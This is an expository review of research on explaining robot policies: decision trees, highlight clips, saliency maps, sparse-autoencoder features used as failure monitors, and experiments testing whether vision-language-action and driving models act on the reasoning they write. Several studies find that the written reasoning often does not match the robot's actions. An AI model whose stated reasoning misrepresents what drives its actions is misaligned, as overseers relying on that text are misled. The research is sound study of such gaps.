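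Ringer and Tokic (2026) write in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* that decision trees extracted from trained policies are often still too large and complex for people to understand. Their program tries small edits to the tree and reruns the policy after each one to measure reward and readability. On standard control tasks and simulated robots, the trees became easier to interpret while performance stayed high.

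On physical robots, trees have done well at choosing what to do next while a separate controller handles the motion. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *ConceptTree* on four tasks: storing fruit and snacks, heating bread, preparing a cola and brewing coffee. A network converts each camera image into scores for concepts such as whether a door is open or an object is inside a container. A tree tests these scores and picks a skill for the controller to carry out. A vision-language model labelled the concepts in the training images, so people did not have to write tests like Hayes and Shah's predicates.

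ConceptTree had the highest overall completion rates of the systems compared, which included a vision-language model that chose skills directly. Its lead was clearest in the more complex tasks. When the robot chose the wrong skill, the researchers could trace the error to a wrong concept score and correct the choice by changing that score. However, the tree learned from examples of correct skill choices rather than from rewards. It also can't explain a clumsy grasp, because the controller produces the grasp.

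### People predict better with trees but prefer text

*Towards reconciling usability and usefulness of policy explanations for sequential decision-making systems* (Tambwekar and Gombolay, 2024) tested whether showing people a policy as a decision tree helps them more than describing it in words. The policy drove a simulated car on a three-lane highway, and its tree had three levels of tests. Each of the 231 participants saw the policy in one of four formats: the tree, a paragraph generated from a template, a simplified and better laid out version of that paragraph, or a program made of if-else statements.

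Participants first watched one of two one-minute videos of a car driven by the same policy. In one video the car reached the finish line, and in the other it crashed. They then watched four short clips, predicted what the car would do next in each, and rated their confidence in each prediction from 0.2 to 1. They then answered the same questions again with an explanation. The main score was the change in confidence-weighted answers, with wrong answers counted as negative. Someone who was wrong with a confidence of 0.6 and then right with a confidence of 0.8 gained 1.4 points.

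People answered about 1.1 more of the four questions correctly with the tree than with the template text, and 1.3 more than with the simplified text, after adjustment for their first answers. But they rated the simplified text as more useful than the tree, so a designer relying on those ratings would have picked a format that helped them less. No format significantly changed trust.

The less computer science experience participants had, the better they did with the simplified text relative to the tree and the program. Those with more experience also had a weaker preference for text over programs. Only 46 participants reported any such experience, so these effects depend on a fairly small group. One participant who received the program called it "functionally useless" for the task.

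Watching the car crash worsened people's attitude to the system, in that they found it less pleasant and less of a good idea. The crash did not change how useful or easy to use they found the system, or how well they predicted what the car would do. The results don't support the broader effect on usefulness that the abstract suggests. The crash may also have reduced trust, although the data did not meet the assumptions of the statistical test.

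### Letting people edit the tree

People who can read a policy might also be able to improve it. In *Designs for Enabling Collaboration in Human-Machine Teaming via Interactive and Explainable Systems*, Paleja, Chang and colleagues (2024) let people rewrite a teammate's tree between rounds of Overcooked-AI, a game in which two players cook and deliver soup.

They trained soft trees with the tests already crisp, so the learning process could adapt to them. Each leaf held probabilities for actions such as fetching an onion. The trees were large during training, and a program then removed tests that could never affect the result. For example, if a branch already requires a part to weigh over 2 kg, a later test for over 1 kg is redundant. This pruning leaves the behaviour unchanged, and here it reduced the trees to two or three leaves.

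Fifty people played four rounds in each of two kitchens. The researchers assigned ten people to each of five teammates:

- a tree that the person could view and edit after each round
- a tree that the program retrained for five minutes after each round and then displayed
- a fixed tree that the person could view
- the same fixed tree, hidden from the person
- a fixed neural network trained with a varied set of partners

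In the editing condition, people could add or remove tests in the tree, up to a depth of four, and change the actions or their probabilities. In the larger kitchen, where players could work alone but earned more by sharing ingredients, people who could edit the tree had significantly higher best scores than those with a fixed tree, whether visible or hidden. Their teams also improved over the four rounds, as did teams whose tree the program retrained. People already familiar with decision trees improved more.

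Viewing the fixed tree gave no measurable benefit over playing with the same tree hidden. With ten people per group, the study could have missed a small benefit. The trees were also so simple that people may have worked out the rule from playing.

The neural network did better than all four tree conditions in the smaller kitchen, where players had to pass items over a barrier. In the larger kitchen, it beat every tree condition except editing, where the difference was not significant. The network was much stronger to begin with, so this was not a fair comparison of readable and unreadable policies. In simulated games in the larger kitchen, it averaged 295 points and the tree 171. A simple hand-written strategy for sharing ingredients scored 408, far more than any of the human teams. Editing made up for some of the tree's weakness, but only for people who could use the editor. The editor's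 usability ratings varied widely and averaged 58; the researchers counted scores above 75 as good.

### Choosing which moments to show

When a policy is too large to read, a person can watch it in action, but most of what a robot does is uneventful. Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, select clips automatically, using the gap between the best and worst Q-values as the importance of a state:

I(s) = max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a), taken over all actions a

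VIPER uses the same quantity to determine in which states its tree must copy the policy well. For the arm at the workbench, two states might have these values.

| State | Hand over | Wait | Put the part down | Importance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Her hand is open and the bench is clear | 6 | 5 | 4 | 6 − 4 = 2 |
| One hand is open and the other is on the bench under the part | 4 | 3 | −10 | 4 − (−10) = 14 |

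The arm hands the part over in both states, but a preview would include the second, where a mistake could crush her fingers.

The HIGHLIGHTS algorithm runs the robot in simulation and keeps clips of the moments around the most important states. A variant compares each new state with the most similar one already selected and keeps the more important of the two, so the clips don't repeat the same scene.

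Amir and Amir tested this with three programs that played Pacman, trained for 200, 400 and 2,000 games. Participants watched five-clip summaries of two programs and chose which one should play for them, earning a bonus if they picked the better player. In the first experiment, with 40 people, the odds of a correct choice were 12 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS as with the first five clips of play, and 2.4 times as high as with random clips. In one comparison the first clips misled participants, apparently because the best program took more risks early in the game. In the second experiment, with 48 people, the HIGHLIGHTS variant helped most with the hardest comparison, between the two weaker programs.

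People's confidence did not reliably match their accuracy. In the second experiment, they chose better with HIGHLIGHTS than with random clips but were no more confident. Amir and Amir suggest that viewers of a short summary may think it is sufficient because they don't know what it leaves out.

The importance score has a flaw when robots have many possible actions. If the arm could also throw the part across the room, that action would have a very low value almost everywhere, so nearly every state would look important.

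### Critical states and when to take control

Someone who supervises a robot needs to know when to step in. Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018), in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, show people critical states, where the robot's choice of action matters greatly. They offer two definitions. A state is critical if the robot's choice of action has low entropy, meaning it nearly always picks from the same few actions, or if its best Q-value exceeds the average by more than a set threshold.

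In the table above, the best value exceeds the average by 1 in the first state and by 5 in the second. Suppose the person in the second state leans across the arm, so that waiting is worth 4 and both other actions are worth −10. Amir and Amir's importance score is still 14, but the gap to the average rises from 5 to 9.3 because only one action is now safe. The gap to the average is therefore less sensitive than the importance score to a single absurd action.

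The entropy definition needs training that rewards the robot for acting as randomly as it can without losing too much reward. The robot then commits to an action only where the choice matters. With ordinary training, it may always choose the same action in a given state, which would make every state look critical.

Huang and colleagues trained two policies for a driving simulator, one for 10,000 rounds and the other for 3,000. The policies crashed about equally often, once per 700 and once per 640 time steps, but the second failed in some simple traffic situations. The researchers sorted the most critical 10% of states into ten groups of similar states and picked one from each. Sixty people saw either these states, ten random ones or a minute of driving, and then rated how likely they would be to take control in several new situations.

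Only people who had seen the critical states were significantly more likely to take control from the worse policy than from the better one. This is better evidence of calibrated trust than a rating of how much people trust the car. But the result combines seven situations, so it doesn't establish that people took over in the ones where the worse policy fails. People who had seen the critical states were also less likely to take over in general, even from the worse policy, which could be dangerous.

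An earlier experiment with 72 people used Pong and planted errors in the critical states. People's trust fell sharply when they saw the program take a wrong action, but did not fall significantly when a critical state was missing or when the program treated an unimportant state as critical. Even when everything they saw was correct, nearly half would have taken control in a critical state.

### What a tree or a preview can hide

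The main danger of a preview is that it can leave out important states, because the robot's own Q-values determine which states are shown. Suppose the arm has never learned that a hand under the part matters, so it values putting the part down at 3 instead of −10. The importance of that state falls from 14 to 1, and it disappears from the preview. The person sees several sensible clips and would have to notice that one is missing. If the arm's policy were a small decision tree, she could look for a test about her other hand and find none.

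A person could not read the half-cheetah tree, which has nearly 5,000 leaves, but a preview of that robot could still be five clips long. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their method places a considerable burden on the user, who has to know the task and guess which other states the robot treats as critical. Amir and Amir suggest combining importance scores from several programs. A state that one robot's program wrongly scores as unimportant could then still appear in its preview if other programs scored it as important.

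## What can be shown of a large neural network that drives a robot?

Many robots now run on networks far too large to turn into a readable decision tree. One such network, the vision-language-action model, is first trained on images and text from the internet. Engineers then train it on recorded robot demonstrations until it can turn camera images and an instruction, such as "put the bowl on the plate", into movements. OpenVLA, which has 7 billion parameters, outputs movements as special tokens, much as a language model outputs words. Other models, such as π0.5 from the company Physical Intelligence, have a second network, the action expert, that generates the movements from what the first network computed.

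Engineers train these networks mostly by imitation and tune only some of them further by reinforcement learning. A policy trained only by imitation has no Q-values or learned reward, so engineers cannot split these into parts such as speed and safety, or use gaps between Q-values to choose which clips to show.

These models usually output a chunk of several movements and carry out part of it before planning again. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Assist*, trained two models on assembly tasks with a human partner and found that the robot sometimes handed over a tool before the person had reached for it. They traced this to the training data. A chunk recorded just before a hand-over begins with waiting and ends with reaching, so the model learns to reach when it should still wait. If the robot explained its early movement by saying "I thought you were ready", the explanation would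 be plausible but wrong, because the cause was how the recordings had been cut into chunks.

### Saliency maps and the stories told from them

Early attempts to explain policies that act on images used saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that affect the output. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2018), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, made such maps for programs that play video games. They blurred one small region of the screen, ran the policy again and measured how much its action scores changed:

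saliency = ½ × Σ (original score − score after blurring)², added up over all actions

Suppose the arm at the workbench scores handing over at 6 and waiting at 5. If blurring the person's hand changes the scores to 4 and 5, the hand's saliency is ½ × 2² = 2. If blurring a mug instead gives 6 and 4.9, the mug's saliency is ½ × 0.1² = 0.005. Repeating this across the image gives a map that is bright at the hand and dark at the mug.

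The saliency map would look the same whether the arm was responding to an open hand ready to take an object or only to a patch of skin colour in that position. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2020) tested interpretations of this kind in video games by changing the game itself. In Breakout, where the player knocks bricks out of a wall, bright areas around a gap in the wall had suggested that the program had learned to aim for such tunnels. If it had, the bright area should have moved with the tunnel when the wall was mirrored, but it did not reliably do so. Atrey and colleagues concluded that saliency maps are useful for suggesting hypotheses, which then need to be tested by experiment.

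The same kind of experiment can test newer explanations. A researcher works out what an explanation predicts, changes the supposed cause, and checks whether the robot's action changes as predicted.

### Reading and forcing internal features

Each layer of a vision-language-action model produces long lists of numbers called activations. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models* (Häon, Stocking and colleagues, 2025) looked for concepts in them. Part of each layer adds up fixed vectors, each multiplied by the activity of one neuron. The researchers found the words in the model's vocabulary that each vector made most likely. They then grouped neurons with related words, such as words about slowness, and held a group's activity at a fixed value while the model ran.

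In simulation, forcing the "fast" neurons in OpenVLA produced movements that were 28% larger on average than forcing the "slow" ones. The researchers also tested π0-FAST, a model related to π0.5, on a real UR5 arm. Forcing the "low" neurons made the arm carry a toy penguin along a lower path, but forcing the "high" ones made little difference. "Slow" and "fast" showed the same pattern, although in that test the arm carried out the unmodified movements while the researchers recorded what the altered model would have done. They suggest that the model may already treat its normal movement as high and fast. Forcing neurons had more effect than adding the same word to the instruction.

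A single neuron often takes part in several concepts, which makes it hard to label. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to separate them. It rebuilds each activation vector as a sum of learned directions, called features, and training minimises

‖activation − reconstruction‖² + λ × (sum of the feature strengths)

The second term penalises every feature in use, so only a few are on at a time. Ideally, each feature stands for one thing, such as "the gripper is about to close".

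Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, named features using a fixed list of concepts. They kept a name only if the concept was true at least 90% of the time when the feature was on, in runs they had not used to choose the name. They then forced individual features on. In OpenVLA, this worked as predicted for 12 of 14 movement concepts. The share of steps in the named direction rose from at most 25% to at least 92%, while forcing on other, randomly chosen features had little effect.

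In π0.5, the features moved the arm along the right axis but in the wrong direction. Forcing the feature named for movement along +x cut the share of steps in that direction from 36% to 6%, while forcing random features gave a share of 48%. Ahmed and colleagues attribute the reversal to the way π0.5 encodes its decisions. The feature's name still correctly describes when the feature is on, so a display could show the name, but an operator who used the feature to steer the arm would send it the wrong way.

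The named features also help detect failures. If a gripper closes short of a bowl, an observer can't tell whether the model had the bowl's position wrong, or had it right and closed the gripper too soon anyway. The features may distinguish the two, because "gripper closing next" can be on while "gripper near the bowl" is off. On four simulated tasks with π0.5, a monitor that used only named features caught 99% of failures, with false alarms in 3% of successful runs. A monitor that used all the activations caught 95%, with false alarms in 6%. On a real Franka arm that placed a pot and lid on a stove, the best version caught 8 of 11 failures, with one false alarm. It typically detected a failure two seconds before the operator stopped the arm.

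A language model turned the record of named features into a short note on each failure. For OpenVLA, 85% to 89% of the language model's answers about events such as the grasp matched the record. But a fluent note that matches the record can still give the wrong diagnosis. The notes identified the right type of failure in only 15 of 48 cases, and in 3 of 8 on the real stove task. The researchers attributed these errors to gaps in their list of concepts, a problem that Hayes and Shah's predicates share.

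### Information the model holds but does not use

A feature can be easy to read without affecting the action. Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, trained simple classifiers on the activations of five vision-language-action models. Classifiers trained on the later layers identified which kind of instruction the model had received with over 99% accuracy. Yet when the researchers told π0.5 not to do a task, it did the task in 29 of 30 runs. A person who relied on a display of the decoded instruction would have been wrong about what the robot was going to do, even though the display was correct.

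The models do use language when the scene doesn't make the goal clear. With an empty instruction, π0.5's success rate fell from 91% to 31.6% on a set of simulated tasks in which each scene largely shows what to do. On another set, in which ten different goals share one scene, it fell from 92.6% to 5.8%.

Grant and colleagues also recorded activations during one task and copied them into the model during another. In simulation, π0.5 almost always followed the movements of the recorded task, regardless of the scene. Two other models did so a little over half the time. On a real UR10e arm, activations from a block-stacking task overrode, in all 26 runs, an instruction to put a soft toy in a bowl. The reverse swap worked in 18 of 26 runs. When the researchers moved the object 10 to 15 cm from its recorded position, the arm went to the old position in all 50 runs, sometimes closing its gripper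 on nothing.

They conclude that the model runs a motor program tied to fixed coordinates, and that this is why small changes to a scene can make such robots fail. The evidence is weaker than it looks from the numbers, because they copied the activations into two layers near the end of the 18-layer action expert. The movement may be almost complete by then, so it isn't surprising that the old movement came out. Without the copied activations, the same robot went to the object's new position. The experiment shows that these layers contain a movement to a place, so labelling them "pick up the block" would be misleading.

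Removing a feature can mislead in the opposite direction, by making a feature the model uses look unimportant. Depending on the model, removing a single feature had no effect in 28% to 92% of the combinations of concept and task that Grant and colleagues tried, probably because several features carry the same concept.

### Models that write their reasoning before acting

Some models write a few sentences before each chunk of movements. DeepThinkVLA describes the scene and its next action, then generates ten steps of movement from the image, the instruction and its own text. In an example from the paper that introduced it, the robot drops some butter, writes that the butter needs to go into the basket, and picks it up again. A comparable model without written reasoning kept repeating a failed grasp. *DeepThinkVLA* (2025) takes this as a sign that the text guides the robot's recovery.

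The example fits that account, but the robot might have picked up the butter without the text. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes functional reasoning, which improves performance, from faithful reasoning, which reflects how the model chose its action. A model could perform better after training with written reasoning even if the text it writes has little to do with a given movement. *Do What You Say* (2025) describes a related gap between the written plan and the physical outcome of the robot's actions.

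One way to test faithfulness is to interrupt the reasoning. *Fast ECoT* (2025) makes a model act after only some of its reasoning steps and measures how much the action differs from the one it produces after completing them all. A large difference shows that the remaining steps affect the action, but not that they do so in the way the text describes. Changing what the text states is a more direct test.

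In *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions*, Trinh, Azam and colleagues (2026) tested DeepThinkVLA on ten simulated tabletop tasks. A program replaced the names of objects in the instruction, the model's reasoning or both, so that "turn on the stove" might become "turn on the cream cheese box". The model attempted the tasks 600 times in each condition.

| Instruction | Reasoning the model acted on | Success |
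|---|---|---|
| Correct | Its own | 97.3% |
| Correct | Its own, with objects renamed | 76.5% |
| Objects renamed | Its own, based on the wrong instruction | 11.5% |
| Objects renamed | What it writes when the instruction is correct | 59.3% |

The important comparison is between the last two rows, where the instruction is equally wrong. Restoring the correct reasoning raised success by 48 percentage points and helped on all ten tasks. All ten goals were possible in the same scene, so only the reasoning could have shown which one was correct. The text clearly affects what this robot does, but less than the researchers expected. They had predicted that success would end up 5 to 15 points below normal, and it was 38 points below.

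### The same model ignores much of what it writes

In *When Reasoning Helps Action*, Karnik, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested the same model and got a very different result. They kept the correct instruction and replaced only the reasoning, with 100 runs per condition.

| Reasoning the model acted on | Success |
|---|---|
| Its own | 86% |
| Corrected | 89% |
| Claims about what it is holding reversed | 87% |
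| Intended action reversed ("grasp" becomes "release") | 91% |
| Gibberish | 90% |
| None | 91% |

None of these differences from the original was significant. The text did affect the movements, since the gripper command changed in about 19% to 27% of the edited chunks, but the changes did not match the meaning of the edits.

The researchers also compared the model's statements about grasping and releasing with what the robot's fingers did next. The fingers moved as stated in 9.0% of cases, moved the opposite way in 14.9% and barely moved in the rest. The last group is hard to interpret because the model may write "grasp the butter" well before the fingers need to close. But when the model wrote that it would release something, the gripper closed nearly three times as often as it opened, so a person deciding when to take an object would do better to ignore this text.

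The two studies conflict less than they first appear to. Trinh and colleagues found that renaming objects in the reasoning lowered performance by 19 points on tasks where language alone determined the goal, but by only 3 to 6 points on three other sets of tasks. Karnik and colleagues kept the instruction correct, so the model could still get its goal from it. DeepThinkVLA's text seems to influence which object the robot goes for but to be a poor guide to what its gripper will do next. Its developers had used reinforcement learning partly to tie its actions more closely to its reasoning.

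### Driving models follow their reasoning more closely

Karnik and colleagues found a stronger connection between written reasoning and planned movement in Alpamayo 1.5, a driving model that also writes its reasoning first. In one scene, the model wrote that it should accelerate because the light was green, although it was turning left and the left-turn arrow was yellow. When the researchers replaced this with reasoning for stopping, the model planned to slow down towards the stop line.

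They then built a system to correct reasoning as the model writes it. A separate network takes in the camera images and the unfinished text, estimates the chance that the reasoning will be correct, and makes better next words more likely when that chance is low. According to an AI judge, this raised the share of correct reasoning from 75.9% to 90.0%. On the 300 simulated drives where the original model had strayed furthest from the recorded route, the collision rate fell from 15.3% to 10.7%. Statements about braking more than doubled, and the total slowing after them nearly tripled.

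The same system also made DeepThinkVLA's reasoning more accurate about what the robot was holding, from 69% to 90%, but the robot's success rate stayed at about 78%. An engineer who checked only the reasoning text would have thought both robots had improved.

Reinforcement learning can improve a model's driving without improving its reasoning. Foutter and colleagues compared an Alpamayo model before and after reinforcement learning, using 200 scenes for which a human annotator judged the reasoning. After the training, the model often predicted a better path even when its reasoning was the same or worse.

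They then trained a different driving model with an extra reward for consistency. A critic network checked whether the description matched the scene, the justification followed from the description, and the planned manoeuvre and path followed from the justification. On new drives in Germany, 61% of the model's outputs were fully consistent, compared with 43% for a version rewarded only for an accurate path. The model's average path error was about 4% higher. The researchers point out that consistency does not prove faithfulness, because a model could choose its path in some other way and write a matching explanation.

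To test the models on rare events, the researchers edited hazards such as fires and falling cyclists into 66 road scenes. The version trained for consistency produced both appropriate reasoning and an appropriate path in 7.6% of scenes (about five), compared with 4.6% (about three) for Alpamayo 1.5. The researchers describe this as a 1.6-fold improvement, but the difference is only about two scenes. In one scene, the version rewarded only for accuracy wrote that it needed to slow down, then planned to speed up.

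### What users make of success rates

Developers usually summarise these models with a success rate, the share of attempts at a task that succeed. This rate doesn't explain the cause of any one action, but it may help someone decide whether to let the robot try. In *How Users Understand Robot Foundation Model Performance through Task Success Rates*, Sheidlower, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied how non-roboticists use such figures. They recruited 112 people online and analysed responses from 101. Each participant considered 16 household tasks, such as moving a bottle of tea to a refrigerator, with different combinations of four kinds of information. After rating the robot, participants watched a real video of it succeeding or failing.

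| Information | Example | Participants who found it useful |
|---|---|---|
| The robot's estimate of its success rate | 1 in 5 | 79% |
| The robot's estimate of how it may fail | It may pick up the wrong object | 63% |
| Its past success rate on a similar task | 4 in 5 | 84% |
| A past failure on a similar task | It grasped the can, then stopped | 71% |

People broadly interpreted the success rates as experts would expect, and higher rates made them more comfortable with letting the robot do the task. Descriptions of failures did not increase comfort, which is reasonable for a warning that the robot may drop a vase, but people still valued them. About as many participants preferred real past results as preferred the robot's estimates. Some said that past results were useful only if the earlier task was similar enough.

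Only the robot's estimate of its success rate significantly improved people's predictions, and those who saw it were right 61.9% of the time. They would have done better by always predicting success, because the researchers chose successful and failed videos in proportion to the tasks' real success rates, which averaged about 66%. This comparison is slightly unfair to participants, because they only rated their confidence and the researchers counted neutral ratings as predictions of failure. The "estimates" were actually real test results, so a robot that had to estimate its own chances would probably help people less.

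Participants may also have been too confident in the robot. When they were most confident that it would succeed, its estimated success rate averaged only about 76%.

When asked what else they wanted to know, participants most often requested more of the same kinds of information. Many also asked about the robot's strength, sensors, and speed, how badly it might fail, whether it could recover, and how it would perform in a different room. In a smaller study, 14 people watched a real robot arm put soup cans on a shelf and sometimes drop them. They raised more practical concerns, including how much space the robot would take up and whether a dropped can would damage a tile floor.

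## What should a robot reveal during a shared task, and when?

People who share a task with a robot have their own work to do, so the robot can show them only a little of its internal state at a time. In *Trust Calibration within a Human-Robot Team*, Wang, Pynadath and Hill (2016) built a robot that could describe each part of its decision model in a sentence, then tested whether such sentences helped people decide when to follow its advice.

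### A sentence for each part of the model

The robot exists only in simulation. It scouts the buildings of a foreign town with a weapons sensor, a camera that can detect gunmen, and a microphone. It declares each building safe or dangerous, and its human teammate then decides whether to put on protective gear before going in. The gear takes 30 seconds to put on and another 30 to take off. If the teammate enters a dangerous building without the gear, she dies in the game and the team has to search the whole town again.

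The robot uses a partially observable Markov decision process, so it has an explicit belief state. A template turns each part of the process into a message.

| Part of the decision model | Example of a message |
|---|---|
| Chosen action | I think the doctor's office is safe |
| Belief state | I am 67% confident in this assessment |
| Likely outcomes | You have a 33% chance of injury if you go in without gear |
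| Observations | My sensors have found traces of dangerous chemicals |
| Sensor accuracy | My camera system misses armed gunmen 30% of the time |
| Expected reward | Going in without gear would be dangerous, and the gear will slow you down a little |

Wang, Pynadath and Hill (2016), in *The Impact of POMDP-Generated Explanations on Trust and Performance in Human-Robot Teams*, a companion paper, give the calculations. The confidence figure is the probability that the robot assigns to its own verdict. For the likely outcome, the robot takes every situation that might be hidden inside the building, multiplies its probability b(s) by the chance of injury in that situation, and adds up the results:

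chance of injury = Σ b(s) × P(injury in s without gear)

If the robot is 67% sure that the building is safe, and any danger is certain to injure, the chance of injury is 0.67 × 0 + 0.33 × 1 = 33%. In this task, the outcome message therefore repeats the confidence message in a form that is easier to act on. If danger caused injury only half the time, the chance of injury would be 16.5%, and the two messages would give the teammate different information.

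For the reward message, the robot calculates the expected reward for each goal separately (the teammate's health and the speed of the mission), much like reward decomposition. It then picks a sentence that people wrote in advance, based on whether each value is positive or negative, and fills in the numbers. The messages are faithful because the robot also uses these numbers to make its choice. But if its model overrates the camera, the confidence figure will be too high.

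### Which advice do people follow?

Wang and colleagues recruited 160 people online and analysed data from 140. Each person carried out three missions of eight buildings each with one of six versions of the robot. Three versions were always right, while the other three sometimes called a dangerous building safe because a faulty camera missed gunmen. Within each set, one version gave only its verdict, one added its confidence, and one added what all three sensors had detected.

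| | No explanation | Confidence | Observations |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Faulty robot** | | | |
| Successful missions | 52.2% | 97.1% | 93.7% |
| Correct decisions | 71.9% | 91.9% | 87.0% |
| Compliance | 74.2% | 84.6% | 81.5% |
| Trust in its ability (1 to 7) | 4.31 | 6.15 | 6.07 |
| Felt understanding (1 to 7) | 3.66 | 5.51 | 5.71 |
| **Perfect robot** | | | |
| Successful missions | 77.4% | 94.7% | 91.7% |
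| Trust in its ability (1 to 7) | 6.39 | 6.18 | 6.57 |

With the faulty robot, both kinds of explanation significantly improved every measure in the table except compliance. People did not follow the robot's advice significantly more often, but they were better at choosing which advice to follow. Because the robot's errors affected about one building in six, the averages imply that people without an explanation followed about 78% of its correct recommendations and 57% of its wrong ones. With the confidence figure, they followed about 96% and 28%, respectively. This is much closer to calibrated trust, as measured by what people did rather than what they reported.

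Missing data could exaggerate the benefit. According to the companion paper, only people who received explanations had incomplete records, so those groups may have lost their least attentive members. But this can't explain the whole effect. The researchers assigned 25 people to the faulty robot that reported its confidence, and 19 remained in the analysis. Even if the other six had failed every mission, the success rate would have been about 74%, well above 52%.

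When the robot was always right, explanations made no significant difference to any measure. Wang and colleagues suggest that people never needed to question this robot, so they may not have read its explanations closely. But mission success was 14 to 17 percentage points higher with explanations, and each group had only 21 to 30 people, so the study could have missed a real benefit.

In an earlier round of the study, the robot's explanation included readings from the weapons sensor and the camera but not the microphone. With the faulty robot, people who got this explanation succeeded in 43.0% of missions, no better than people who got none. The readings might lead someone to suspect the camera, but they didn't help her decide whether to put the gear on. The microphone provides separate evidence, since it may pick up a hostile conversation in a room where the camera detects nobody. The researchers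 also shortened the message when they added the microphone, so the comparison between rounds doesn't isolate the effect of the microphone reading.

### Why did people trust a faulty robot more?

Trust in the robot with the faulty camera rose from 4.31 to above 6, about as high as trust in the perfect robot, even though nobody had repaired the camera. A designer who looked only at these ratings could not have told the two robots apart.

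Wang and colleagues reply that people may have trusted the robot more because it had become more useful. They contrast their explanations with those in an older study, where people learned before the task why a system might make mistakes. That information more or less excused the mistakes, since it couldn't help people with any particular decision. A robot that reports low confidence when it is likely to be wrong is a better teammate than one that always expresses the same confidence.

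The two-sensor explanation supports this reply. It didn't help people decide, and their trust stayed at 4.28. If people trusted any robot that explained itself, the rating should have risen with this explanation too.

Usefulness may not be the only reason, though. Gurney, Pynadath and Wang (2023), in *My Actions Speak Louder Than Your Words*, reanalysed this study and a later one. Among people who worked with the same robot and saw the same mistakes, those who happened to make more correct choices rated it as more benevolent. Each additional correct choice went with a rating 0.10 to 0.13 points higher on the seven-point scale. Evidence for a similar effect on ratings of ability was weak. Still, missions with explanations went much better, and people whose missions went well may have given the robot some of the credit for their own decisions.

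The ratings of understanding are harder to defend. People who received only a confidence figure felt they understood how the robot made decisions, although the figure contains nothing about the robot's sensors or reasoning. Wang and colleagues found this concerning, and they did not test what people actually understood.

In a follow-up study, *Is It My Looks?*, Wang, Pynadath and colleagues (2018) had 61 students at a US military academy each work with eight robots, on one 15-building mission per robot. Every robot was wrong about three buildings. Half the robots reported their confidence, and half gave no explanation. After each mission, participants had to name the robot parts that needed repair.

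| | No explanation | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 69% | 85.1% |
| Compliance | 89.3% | 78.9% |
| Trust in its ability (1 to 7) | 2.99 | 5.07 |
| Felt understanding (1 to 7) | 2.75 | 3.65 |
| Score on the repair question (0 to 1) | 0.41 | 0.28 |

The confidence figure improved decisions again. Judging by the averages, people followed nearly all of the wrong recommendations without it and about a third with it. Those who saw it also felt that they understood the robot better, but they were worse at identifying what was broken. The researchers suggest that people with no explanation had to work out the fault themselves, while the others relied on the number.

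A person needs only the chance of danger to decide well whether to wear the gear. In this version of the task, it takes 40 seconds to put the gear on and take it off, and an injury adds 180 seconds. Wearing the gear therefore saves time on average whenever the chance of danger is above 40/180, or about 22%. A person can apply this rule without knowing that the robot has a camera. A technician who has to repair the robot needs its observations, or a record of which sensor's readings didn't match what was in the building.

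Half of the robots also admitted each mistake and promised to learn from it. This had no significant effect on trust, decisions or understanding, perhaps because participants never worked with the same robot again and could not see whether it had improved.

### A robot that is still learning

All of these robots planned from a model that people had given them. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning in Human-Robot Teams*, Pynadath, Gurney and Wang (2022) gave the same task to a robot that learned by model-free reinforcement learning, so it had no model whose parts could fill the templates. According to Gurney and colleagues, the robot represented its current policy as a decision tree. It explained a decision by describing the path through the tree, for example by reporting that it had assessed a place as dangerous because its sensor had detected chemicals. It explained what it had learned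 by describing how the tree had changed since the last update.

Participants searched 45 buildings with one of three versions of the robot. The first gave only its verdict, the second also explained the decision, and the third added what it had learned. After a mistake, the third version said that its estimate was wrong, that it had updated its model, and whether it would give the same advice for the same readings in future. These updates keep the person informed when the policy changes.

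The version that explained its learning led to significantly higher compliance and more correct decisions than either of the others, including the one that explained only its decision. The effect seemed to come from cases where the robot advised against wearing the gear, when following its advice is riskier. All three versions were equally reliable, so the experiment doesn't show whether people would be more cautious with a less reliable robot.

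The explanations also accounted for little of how people behaved. *Comparing Psychometric and Behavioral Predictors of Compliance During Human-AI Interactions* (Gurney, Pynadath and Wang, 2023) reanalyzed data from 148 of the participants and found that the version of the robot accounted for about 4% of the variation in compliance. People's early choices predicted more. Those who followed the robot's advice in the first building followed about 12 percentage points more of its later advice than those who didn't. The robot first made a mistake in the sixth building, and people who followed its advice in the seventh followed about 19 points more of the remaining advice than those who didn't.

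In this experiment, each extra point on a standard questionnaire about people's general disposition to trust predicted about 5 points less compliance, the opposite of what its designers would expect. A robot that adapts its explanations could therefore learn more from a person's choice just after a mistake than from a questionnaire. Someone who ignores the next recommendation may need a fuller explanation than someone who follows it.

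### Speech, lights, augmented reality and live displays

The channel also affects what a person can take in. Text stays available, but she has to look at a screen to read it. Speech leaves her eyes free, but a sentence takes a few seconds and she may miss it in a noisy workshop. Fernandes and Sardinha (2026) compared text and speech in *Evaluating XAI Support From A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Policy in Human-Agent Collaboration*, using explanations from a learned policy.

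A light is quicker than either. The arm at the workbench could show green when its probability that the person is ready exceeds 0.7, its threshold for handing over the part, and amber below that. She could read the light out of the corner of her eye, but she would have to learn the code first, and she couldn't tell from an amber light that the arm had misread her open hand. Robots can also give emotional signals, which researchers have studied mainly while a person is teaching the robot.

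Augmented reality draws the robot's information over the person's view of the room. Tabrez considers this better than sentences when several possibilities remain and the plan keeps changing. He and his co-authors built MARS, a system in which robots and a person search for hidden targets. The robots keep a map of the probability that each location contains a target. The display can show the person which way to go, the probabilities, or both.

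The researchers tested MARS in a three-dimensional version of Minesweeper. Showing both the recommended action and the probabilities improved trust and performance, made people more independent, and made them feel better able to interpret the system. The greater independence makes sense because a recommendation alone is quick to follow but gives people no grounds for disagreeing with it. Some participants were still frustrated when the recommended path suddenly changed, and wanted to know why.

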